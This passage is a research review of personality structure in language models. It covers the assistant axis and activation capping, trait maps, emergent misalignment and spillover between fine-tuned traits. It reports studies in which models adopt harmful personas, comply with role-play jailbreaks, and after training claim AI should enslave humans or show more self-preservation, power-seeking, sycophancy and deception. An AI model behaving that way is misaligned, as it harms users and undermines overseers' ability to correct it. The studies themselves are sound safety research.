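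A steering experiment gets around this problem. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the assistant-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions, which had not been trained as assistants, as those models completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered toward the assistant end, the base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a religious purpose. They also more often called themselves friendly or kind. The axis therefore has meaning even before assistant training, and the team infers that the assistant character draws on helpful human characters in the original training text.

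### Steering and drift

In trained models, the axis affects whether the model keeps its own identity. The team chose 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that models normally play while still calling themselves an AI, and asked questions like "What is your name?" When steered away from the assistant end, all three models more often answered as someone else. Llama did so most readily, with an even mix of human and nonhuman characters. Gemma mostly took on nonhuman characters, and Qwen made up human biographies. As a debugger, Qwen called itself Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

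Steering toward the assistant end made the models more resistant to prompts that assign a character in order to get harmful help. Activation capping, which raises any projection below a set minimum to that minimum, also made them more resistant. At the best settings the team found, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

Models can also move along the axis without steering. The team had other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Coding conversations kept the models near the assistant end, and writing conversations mostly did too. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it.

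The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the next answer's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message and not on the model's previous position. But if successive messages were unrelated, the latest one should explain about half as much of the variance in the change as in the position, which is well above 10%. Messages within a conversation probably resemble one another, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the whole conversation.

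Drift from the assistant is somewhat useful as a warning of harmful answers. When a first turn asked the model to play a role, the answer's position on the axis correlated at .39 to .52 with how often the model then complied with a harmful request. Harmful answers very rarely followed answers near the assistant end. However, distance alone doesn't show whether a role is malicious. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

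### The axis in 31 languages

The assistant axis can differ between languages within a single model. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) used translated prompts to compute the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged .743 and ranged from .378 for Swahili to .911 for Spanish.

Sampling noise explains little of the gap. Two separate English runs agreed at .969 and two Swahili runs at .886, so correcting for noise raises the Swahili figure only from .378 to about .41 (.378 / √(.969 × .886)). Similarity tended to be higher for languages with more text on the web (a rank correlation of .774). Chinese was an exception, at .621 despite being well represented online. Nobody checked the machine translations by hand, so poorer translation into less common languages could account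 for part of the pattern.

The differences had only a modest effect on steering. When Yoo and colleagues pushed the model away from the assistant end, using a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by 2.1 percentage points more than using the English axis. Fixed thresholds transfer less well, since a capping threshold set on English would leave the model's default state unchanged in English but alter it in all 30 other languages. A score on the English axis therefore can't be read the same way in another language, even for the same model.

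### A trait map compared with human impressions

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) derives a human counterpart to such a map from how people judge others, using 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters that volunteers had made in an online quiz. Each rating places a character on a scale between two poles, such as cowardly and brave. Two scales are close in the map if characters who score high on one also tend to score high on the other.

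To build the model's map, the team asked Qwen 2.5-7B to respond to everyday situations as a character from each end of a scale, then subtracted the average activations for one end from those for the other. This gave usable directions for 385 scales. Two scales are close in this map if their directions correlate across the activation's 3,584 entries.

A Mantel test measures whether two maps have the same structure. It takes every pair of traits and correlates how close the pair is in one map with how close it is in the other. Here is an example with three traits:

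| | Human map | Model map |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and warm | .8 | .6 |
| Kind and clever | .2 | .1 |
| Warm and clever | .1 | .2 |

The two columns correlate at .95. With 385 traits there are 73,920 pairs, and an ordinary significance test would treat these as independent even though each trait appears in 384 of them. The Mantel test instead repeatedly shuffles the trait labels on one map and recalculates the correlation. For example, swapping "kind" and "clever" in the model map above changes its column to .2, .1 and .6, and the correlation falls to −.45. If almost no shuffle produces a correlation as high as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

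The real maps correlated at .765, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close. Some of that agreement is expected, because any model of language will place near-synonyms together, but leaving out pairs within groups of near-synonyms lowered the correlation only to .708. Removing the largest component of the model's map lowered it to .614, so the agreement doesn't come from one dominant axis alone.

The use of named characters is a more serious problem. A typical prompt told the model that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. For each scale, the team chose the five characters people had rated highest and the five they had rated lowest. If people consider the same characters kind and warm, the prompts for those two scales will share names, which will make the scales' directions more similar. Information from the human map could enter the model's map this way, although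 Geng and colleagues state that their procedure gave the model no information about how traits relate.

Their check without names is therefore the better estimate. On the 220 scales that worked with every kind of prompt, the correlation fell from .775 with both names and traits in the prompts to .635 with traits alone. The check also covers fewer of the traits that matter most for safety, because the model often refused to act out the harmful end of a scale without a character to play. Of 54 morally loaded scales, 18 had too few usable responses at that end.

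Two components account for most of the variance in the model's map. The largest explains 37% and runs from knowledgeable, precise and diligent to ignorant, vague and lazy. The next explains 22% and runs from warm, friendly and forgiving to cold, unfriendly and vengeful. The two components resemble the axes of competence and warmth that psychologists found in the 1960s in people's impressions of one another. The team identified these components from the scales with the highest loadings, so the match in content is less exact than the Mantel correlation.

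The directions also work on text that the model didn't write. When Qwen read the lines of 256 characters whose names had not appeared in the prompts, the trait profiles from its activations had a median correlation of .33 with the human ratings. The directions pick up how a character talks, which can differ from how the character behaves. Little John's blunt speech, for example, made him look cold and self-interested, whereas people rate him as a warm companion.

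### The Big Five inside models

Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, recovered something like the Big Five without using activations. Language models read 208 personal stories and assigned a probability to each of 100 adjectives as a description of the author. The first five components corresponded, in order, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

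The number five is much less surprising given where the stories came from. GPT-4 wrote them under instructions that covered all 32 combinations of high and low Big Five traits, so they varied along those five dimensions by design. The adjectives came from a list that a psychologist had compiled to mark the same five. The result shows that models can detect these differences and match them to the right words, but it can't show that five dimensions would emerge from the stories of real people.

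The match is also imperfect. "Careless" had the highest loading on the supposed extraversion component, and "introspective" the lowest. Still, each component predicted its own trait well, correctly classifying 73% to 90% of the authors as high or low. Llama 3.1 70B did better before it was trained to follow instructions (79% against 71% on average), which suggests that this knowledge comes from the original training text.

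The five traits overlap inside a model. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each trait from responses labeled high or low on it. The table gives the cosine similarities between these directions.

| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .33 | .68 | .37 | −.48 |
| Conscientiousness | | .04 | .33 | −.41 |
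| Extraversion | | | .25 | −.46 |
| Agreeableness | | | | −.55 |

The direction for neuroticism points away from those for the four socially approved traits, which all point at least slightly the same way. A single direction would account for about 52% of the variation among the five, much like the general good-to-bad factor in trait words. *PERSONA* (2026) found that directions for individual traits also overlap. Those for "nervous" and "careless" are positively related, perhaps because texts often describe anxious people as distracted.

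Steering along one direction also shifts the model along any direction that overlaps with it. If two directions have a cosine similarity of .68, moving one unit along the first raises the score on the second by .68. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls such directions entangled and notes that some entanglement may be part of the concepts themselves; for example, toxic text is usually negative in tone. When Bhandari and colleagues made all five directions perpendicular to one another, steering became much less effective.

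By contrast, Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found that the directions for the Big Five traits in Llama 3.3 70B were nearly at right angles to one another. They had the model answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait's score.

The two methods could disagree because they measure different things. Suppose one entry of the activation tracks warmth and another tracks diligence, and the two correlate at .6 across characters. Warm characters will then be more diligent on average than cold ones, so subtracting averages gives (1, .6) for warmth and (.6, 1) for diligence, which have a cosine similarity of .88. Regression weights each entry by how much it helps predict a trait once the other entry is known. This gives (1, 0) for warmth and (0, 1) for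 diligence, which are at right angles.

Near-zero similarities between trait directions found by regression are not strong evidence that the model treats the five traits as independent. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, which left at most 41 data points per trait to fit a direction with thousands of entries. Many directions would fit so few points, and unrelated directions in so large a space have near-zero similarity anyway. The directions did separate adjectives from opposite ends of each trait, so they aren't just noise, but they shifted answers mainly in forced-choice questions and had limited influence on open-ended writing.

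### Knowing how traits go together

These maps look much more human than the questionnaire results, in which four of the five dimensions merged across 244 models. The two findings are compatible because a map shows how a model represents the relations between traits, while the model's own traits depend on where it usually is on that map and how it responds there. Two models with the same map could therefore have opposite dispositions, and models that represent traits differently could have the same disposition.

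Traits can merge in a comparison across models even if they lie at right angles inside every model. For example, if training pushes some models further than others toward both warmth and competence, the two scores will rise together across models.

The comparison with human impressions is evidence about what the model knows about personality. Geng and colleagues instructed their model to act out both ends of every scale, so the map would look much the same whether the model was kind or cruel by default. They also note that finding a structure that matches human impressions doesn't show that the model uses that structure. The adjectives, the Big Five directions and the components of the role map are also mainly evidence about what the model knows.

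Evidence about a model's disposition has to come from what it does when nobody assigns it a character. Such evidence includes the default assistant's position, the drift in ordinary conversations, and the different identities that models adopt under steering. Gemma's default answers lie closest to the trait vectors for calm and methodical, Qwen's to those for pensive and educational, and Llama's to those for strategic and patient. These would be differences in personality if they held up, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether observers of the three models' behavior would describe them with these traits.

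Which traits a model has also depends on what counts as the individual. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe persona vectors as organizing dispositional profiles, from which a model selects one that suits the context. They consider several candidates for the subject of an LLM's mental states, including the model as it runs in a single conversation and the persona it adopts there. If the persona is the individual, a model playing a demon contains a malicious individual while the role lasts. If the individual is the model across all its conversations, the demon's answers show only that the model can portray malice, and how malicious the model itself is depends on how often such a persona appears without being requested.

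### A trait, a role or a scale of desirability

The assistant axis is a role axis by construction, because it contrasts one character with the average of many others. The steering results fit that description, since moving along the axis changes the identity given in the model's responses.

It is less clearly a trait axis, because a model's position changes with the subject of the conversation, so a single measurement reflects something closer to a state. A model's average position over many kinds of conversation could still reflect a trait, such as how firmly it stays in its default role. Since positions in different models aren't directly comparable, researchers could compare how easily the same prompts make each model adopt another identity. Llama did so most easily in the steering experiment, but three models are too few to establish a dimension.

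Desirability explains part of the pattern. The first trait component has conscientious or supportive traits at one end and petty or irreverent ones at the other, and in Llama it looks like a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. The trait vectors closest to the assistant end of Qwen's axis include "transparent" and "grounded", while those furthest from it include "subversive". The largest component in the human comparison runs from diligent and precise to lazy and vague. It could be partly the same axis, because developers also want an assistant to be diligent and precise, but nobody has yet computed both directions in one model.

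But the roles furthest from the assistant include bards, hermits and wanderers, who are strange or poetic but not wicked, and desirability alone would not put an angel as far away as a demon. The axis seems to measure how much a role resembles a sober, helpful professional, which only partly overlaps with being good. Researchers could test this by having people rate all 275 roles on how much they like the character and how much it resembles an assistant, then checking which rating better predicts a role's position.

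## What happens to other traits when one is trained

Correlations between models can't show whether two habits share a cause. To help find out, researchers can train a copy of one model to refuse more, then check whether it also warns more.

Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, explain why collecting more correlations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose fear and loathing go together in a group of people because some of them are depressed. If each condition is either present or absent, there are five unknown probabilities: how common depression is, and how likely fear and loathing each are with and without it. Data on fear and loathing supply only three independent numbers, so infinitely many sets of probabilities fit perfectly. Factor analysis has a similar problem because rotating the factors doesn't change how well they fit. But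 solutions that fit equally well can predict different results from an intervention, so an experiment can rule some of them out.

In the one-factor model, $x_i = \lambda_i F + e_i$, training that raises the factor $F$ by 1 raises refusing by .9 and warning by .8, their loadings on $F$. Training that changes only the part specific to refusing leaves warning unchanged. Habits that rise together are therefore evidence for a common cause, but a habit that doesn't change is weaker evidence against one, because the training may have affected only the part specific to its target.

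This reasoning assumes that training acts directly on one trait. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* uses the term "fat-handed" for interventions that affect several variables at once. For example, a peer support group may motivate people to take their medication, but the company may also improve their mood, so an improved mood doesn't prove that the medication worked. Similarly, example answers that show narcissism may also be more confident or less polite than usual, and a model trained on them can learn these traits too.

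### Emergent misalignment and the persona selection model

The best-known side effect of training is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes harmful behavior in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then claimed, for example, that AI should enslave humans. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models in the original experiments gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

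Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer the explanation that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and later training refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to the assistant being a helpful character, who adds security holes without being asked 2% of the time, and 5% to it being a malicious one, who does so 60% of the time. After one example of insecure code that the user didn't ask for, the probability of the malicious character rises to .03 / (.03 + .019), or 61%. If the user had asked for insecure code, and both characters would have supplied it equally often, the probability would stay at 5%.

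On this account, training one trait should also strengthen the other traits that characters with that trait usually have. Marks and colleagues don't know how complete the account is, and they think the strict version, in which training only changes the probabilities of existing characters, is somewhat too strong.

Some evidence from activations supports the idea that training draws on characters a model already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that existed before the harmful training. Removing them from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without the harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations on the test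 questions before training partly predicted how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

It is less clear that the resulting misalignment is a single trait. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and incorrect legal advice. They measured changes in eight behaviors, among them deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. To estimate how many dimensions these changes have, they calculated

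$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. This number is 1 if all the variance lies along one component and 8 if it is spread equally over eight. The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when the team shuffled the data. The first component explained 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviors loaded positively on it.

One large component is what we'd expect if some models simply change more than others when trained, which is a simpler explanation than a general misalignment axis. The team subtracted each dataset's average before the analysis, so much of the remaining variation was between models. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible change, the average shift was .565 for Ministral-3-14B and .001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen may have changed so little because the training method reached fewer parts of its unusual architecture.

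Deception varied most independently of the other traits, with a loading of .86 on the second component. Different forms of sycophancy also changed separately. After training on bad data, models agreed more with users' political views (a shift of .25) but were no more likely to back down when asked "Are you sure?" (.005). This matches the behavioral tests in which models ranked differently depending on how the test invited agreement.

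### Measuring spillover among 24 traits

Emergent misalignment studies usually start from bad data and look for bad results. Hunter and colleagues, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, instead tried to raise 24 traits, good and bad, and measured every other trait each time. Their list includes power-seeking, sycophancy, narcissism, cooperation, caring about the user and claiming to be sentient. They used four methods:

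- a system prompt that asks for the trait
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when a judge finds more of the trait in its answers

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Each trait had at least 100 test questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored the answers from 0 to 100. The team excluded 24 of the 240 attempts to raise a trait because the trait moved too little or in the wrong direction. In both assistant-trained models, fine-tuning on examples failed to raise agreeableness or caring about the user, perhaps because these traits were already high.

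Spillover is the change in trait $B$ when the researchers raise trait $A$ in model $M$ with method $E$:

$$S_{M,E}(A \to B) = z_B(M_{A,E}) - z_B(M)$$

Here $M_{A,E}$ is the model after the intervention. A model's standardized score on trait $B$ is

$$z_B(X) = \frac{1}{\sigma_B}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \operatorname{logit}\!\left(\frac{s_p + 0.5}{101}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

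where $s_p$ is the judge's score on question $p$, $n$ is the number of questions, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the logit values over all versions of the model made with that method. The logit gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 10 to 20 adds .79 before division by $\sigma_B$, whereas a rise from 50 to 60 adds only .40. This makes sense for a trait like spitefulness, where going from almost none to a little is a notable change.

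Side effects were common but smaller than the intended effects. The average absolute change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait (a median ratio of .27). The ratio stayed between .20 and .31 across methods, model families and model sizes. Interventions that changed the target trait more also tended to change other traits more.

A quarter probably overstates how much the traits have in common, because averaging absolute values keeps random errors from canceling out. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on neutral examples that targeted no particular trait, and in Qwen3.5-9B this shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover.

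### What predicts the side effects

The team tried several ways to predict how fine-tuning on examples of one trait would change the others. The table gives the rank correlation between each set of predictions and the changes observed.

| Forecast based on | Correlation with spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | .71 |
| A system prompt in the same model | .58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | .58 |
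| Reinforcement learning in the same model | .42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | .35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | .34 |
| Correlations between human traits | .32 |
| The model's own predictions | .24 |
| The reverse effect, of $B$ on $A$ | .18 |

Agreement across models is the best evidence that spillover has a stable structure. But the three models learned from the same 50 examples per trait, so anything else those examples taught would also appear in all three. In reinforcement learning, each model learns from its own answers instead, and agreement was still .63. However, the same judge rewarded all three models, so biases in its scoring could account for some of that agreement.

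Different training methods had noticeably different side effects, even when targeting the same trait in the same model. The effects of putting example answers in the prompt predicted those of fine-tuning well in the base model (.67) but poorly in its assistant-trained version (.16). A relation between two traits that appears with only one method is weak evidence for an axis, because the method itself may produce it. Hunter and colleagues see the differences between methods as a problem for the persona selection model, which doesn't explain why the method should matter so much.

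Fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B tended to change in the same ways whichever trait was trained, and this shared change, which the team calls drift, made up a large share of the spillover. On average, the copies claimed sentience more (.72), complied more with harmful requests (.56) and showed less care for the user (−.99). Drift across the 24 traits correlated at .88 with the difference between the assistant-trained model and its base version, so fine-tuning seems to undo some of the assistant training.

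The source of the training examples can also affect a model's other traits. In an earlier experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers from three other models. Llama's traits shifted strongly toward those of Qwen3-8B (a correlation of .90) and GPT-4.1 mini (.71), but the match with Nemotron (.38) was no better than chance. Training on another model's answers is therefore a fat-handed intervention, because a dataset meant to teach one trait can also pass on the general manner of the model that wrote it.

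Drift may also explain why the reverse effect predicts so poorly. If $A$ and $B$ share a cause, raising either should move the other in the same direction. But suppose training either trait raises the other by .3, while fine-tuning of any kind adds .6 to $B$ and subtracts .9 from $A$. Training $A$ would then appear to raise $B$ by .9, and training $B$ would appear to lower $A$ by .6, even though the underlying relation is symmetric. With reinforcement learning, the reverse effect was a much better predictor (.56), which fits shared causes better.

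### Harmless traits that raise harmful ones

Some of the strongest side effects came from traits that sound harmless. The table gives spillover from fine-tuning, averaged over the three models.

| Trait raised | Other trait | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +.84 |
| Risk affinity | Compliance with harmful requests | +.65 |
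| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +.56 |

Hunter and colleagues also report that models trained to claim sentience often become more power-seeking. A character who believes it has experiences might well want to survive and gain control over its situation, so the persona selection model can explain both effects. But the judge scored only written answers, and the models had no real permissions or resources to gain.

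Some of the apparent effect of training for cooperation may be drift from fine-tuning itself, since nearly any fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-9B more compliant with harmful requests and less caring. The cooperative model also became more punitive and less agreeable (−.52), and it cared less about the user (−.52). A tendency to go along with whatever users want wouldn't explain these changes.

### How far human psychology helps

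If models learn traits from human characters, the correlations between traits in people should predict how training one trait changes the others. To test this, the team gave Claude Opus 5.5 a summary of findings on human personality and had it predict the effect of training each trait on every other trait. In people, for example, honesty-humility correlates at about −.40 with narcissism, so training a model to be honest and humble should make it less narcissistic.

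Claude's predictions from the human findings correlated at .32 with the spillover from fine-tuning, and at .41 for the trait pairs with the strongest human evidence. The models' own spillover patterns agreed with one another at only about .69, so .32 is a fair part of what anyone could achieve without studying a particular model. But Claude did just as well (about .35) when told to use its intuition or any approach it liked. The human findings therefore did not measurably improve its predictions, though its guesses may have drawn on the same knowledge of people.

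Correlations between traits in humans worked best for predicting changes in narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence (.49 to .71), but were useless for self-preservation (−.14). They predicted that training for cooperation would make models kinder and less willing to cause harm, but the opposite happened.

The predictions also missed effects that go only one way. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by .59, almost exactly as predicted, but training for narcissism left honesty-humility nearly unchanged (−.08). Training for spitefulness made models more power-seeking (.43), while training for power-seeking barely affected spitefulness (.12). The narcissism result is hard to reconcile with the idea that narcissism and honesty-humility are opposite ends of one axis. However, the narcissism training could have had a narrow effect,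 for instance if its examples taught the model to boast without changing the rest of its manner.

### Three clusters of traits

Hunter and colleagues also treated the altered versions of each model as a population and looked for factors. They subtracted the average effect of each method, then analyzed 19 traits with counterparts in human psychology across 73 to 89 versions of each model. Three factors accounted for about half the variance. The table shows a short label for each factor and every trait with a loading of at least .40 in absolute value.

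| Factor | Traits that rise | Traits that fall |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | narcissism .86, claiming superintelligence .85, risk affinity .83, power-seeking .81, sycophancy .73, claiming sentience .54, acquiring resources .51 | |
| Care | agreeableness .88, caring about the user .83, caring about animals .59, virtue ethics .50 | punitiveness −.68, spitefulness −.44, neuroticism −.43 |
| Principled honesty | honesty-humility .92, cooperation .78, rule-based ethics .75 | |

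Power-seeking and sycophancy load on the same factor, even though one suggests dominance and the other submission. Malice, meaning spite and punitiveness, is at the low end of a separate factor, care. If these factors are right, a model can become more power-hungry without becoming crueler. Self-preservation and utilitarian ethics don't clearly belong to any factor.

The same three factors appeared in all three models, with congruence coefficients of at least .92, compared with .58 for the best 5% of shuffled data. These results are not fully independent, because two of the models are versions of Qwen3.5-9B and the team tried to induce the same traits in each model with largely the same materials. If the narcissism examples also happened to be sycophantic, narcissism and sycophancy would rise together in all three models.

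The number of factors depends on which versions the analysis includes. An automatic rule supported three factors for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron. When the analysis included only the versions fine-tuned to raise a trait (14 to 18 per model), the rule supported one or two. The analysis also can't show whether refusal or hallucination has an axis of its own, because it left out compliance with harmful requests and overconfidence, and the full set of traits had no measure of fabrication.

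Domingues and colleagues found one dominant component, while this analysis found three factors. An important difference is that all of their measures and datasets concerned bad behavior. A model that gets worse in every respect will produce one axis. Training for both good and bad traits allows the traits to vary separately.

### The same factors in activations

If the clusters had common causes inside the model, one might expect to find them in its activations. An appendix to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* describes a search for them. The search used an older model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and an earlier version of the data, for which the behavioral analysis gave six factors instead of three.

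The team recorded activations on 50 neutral prompts for each of 24 fine-tuned copies and subtracted the original model's activations to get a direction for each copy. A drift shared by all 24 accounted for about 52% of each direction's length. The cosine similarities of all 276 pairs were positive, from .09 to .84, even for traits that were behavioral opposites.

The drift alone could hide opposition between traits. If two directions share a component of length .52 and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is about .52² = .27. It would fall below zero only if the remaining parts had a similarity below about −.37. Even after the team removed the shared direction, which makes the comparison more informative, supposedly opposite traits were no more opposed than random pairs.

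Of the six behavioral factors, only Empathy reappeared in the activations above chance. The two kinds of evidence do not agree on the other five, but the test was hard. It used neutral prompts, which may activate little related to spite even in a spiteful model, whereas trait vectors usually come from answers that display the trait. Nobody has yet repeated the search with the three newer factors.

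### Training for warmth

The most detailed study of a single side effect is about training models to be warm, which chatbot developers do deliberately. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses and asked them questions about medicine, conspiracy theories, common misconceptions and trivia.

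The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the higher error rates. Three of the models were also trained on cold, concise versions of the same responses, and their error rates changed little or fell. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and only the smallest did worse on a test of general knowledge. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in error rates only to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

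Ibrahim and colleagues call the warm models' increased endorsement of wrong beliefs sycophancy, but most of the increase may have another cause. The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user gave no opinion to agree with, so only the additional 4 points or so are specific to agreeing. The rest could come from handling facts more casually, perhaps because the warm people in the training text write that way.

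The side effect may also be avoidable, since Isley and colleagues made models more receptive without making them more deferential. In the three-factor analysis, agreeableness and sycophancy load on different factors, which is surprising if warmth generally leads to sycophancy. The studies may disagree because the study of warm models counted factual errors, while the three-factor analysis had a judge rate the answers for sycophancy. Fine-tuning also did not raise agreeableness in two of the three models in the three-factor analysis, so it included few cases of the kind of training that made the warm models less accurate.
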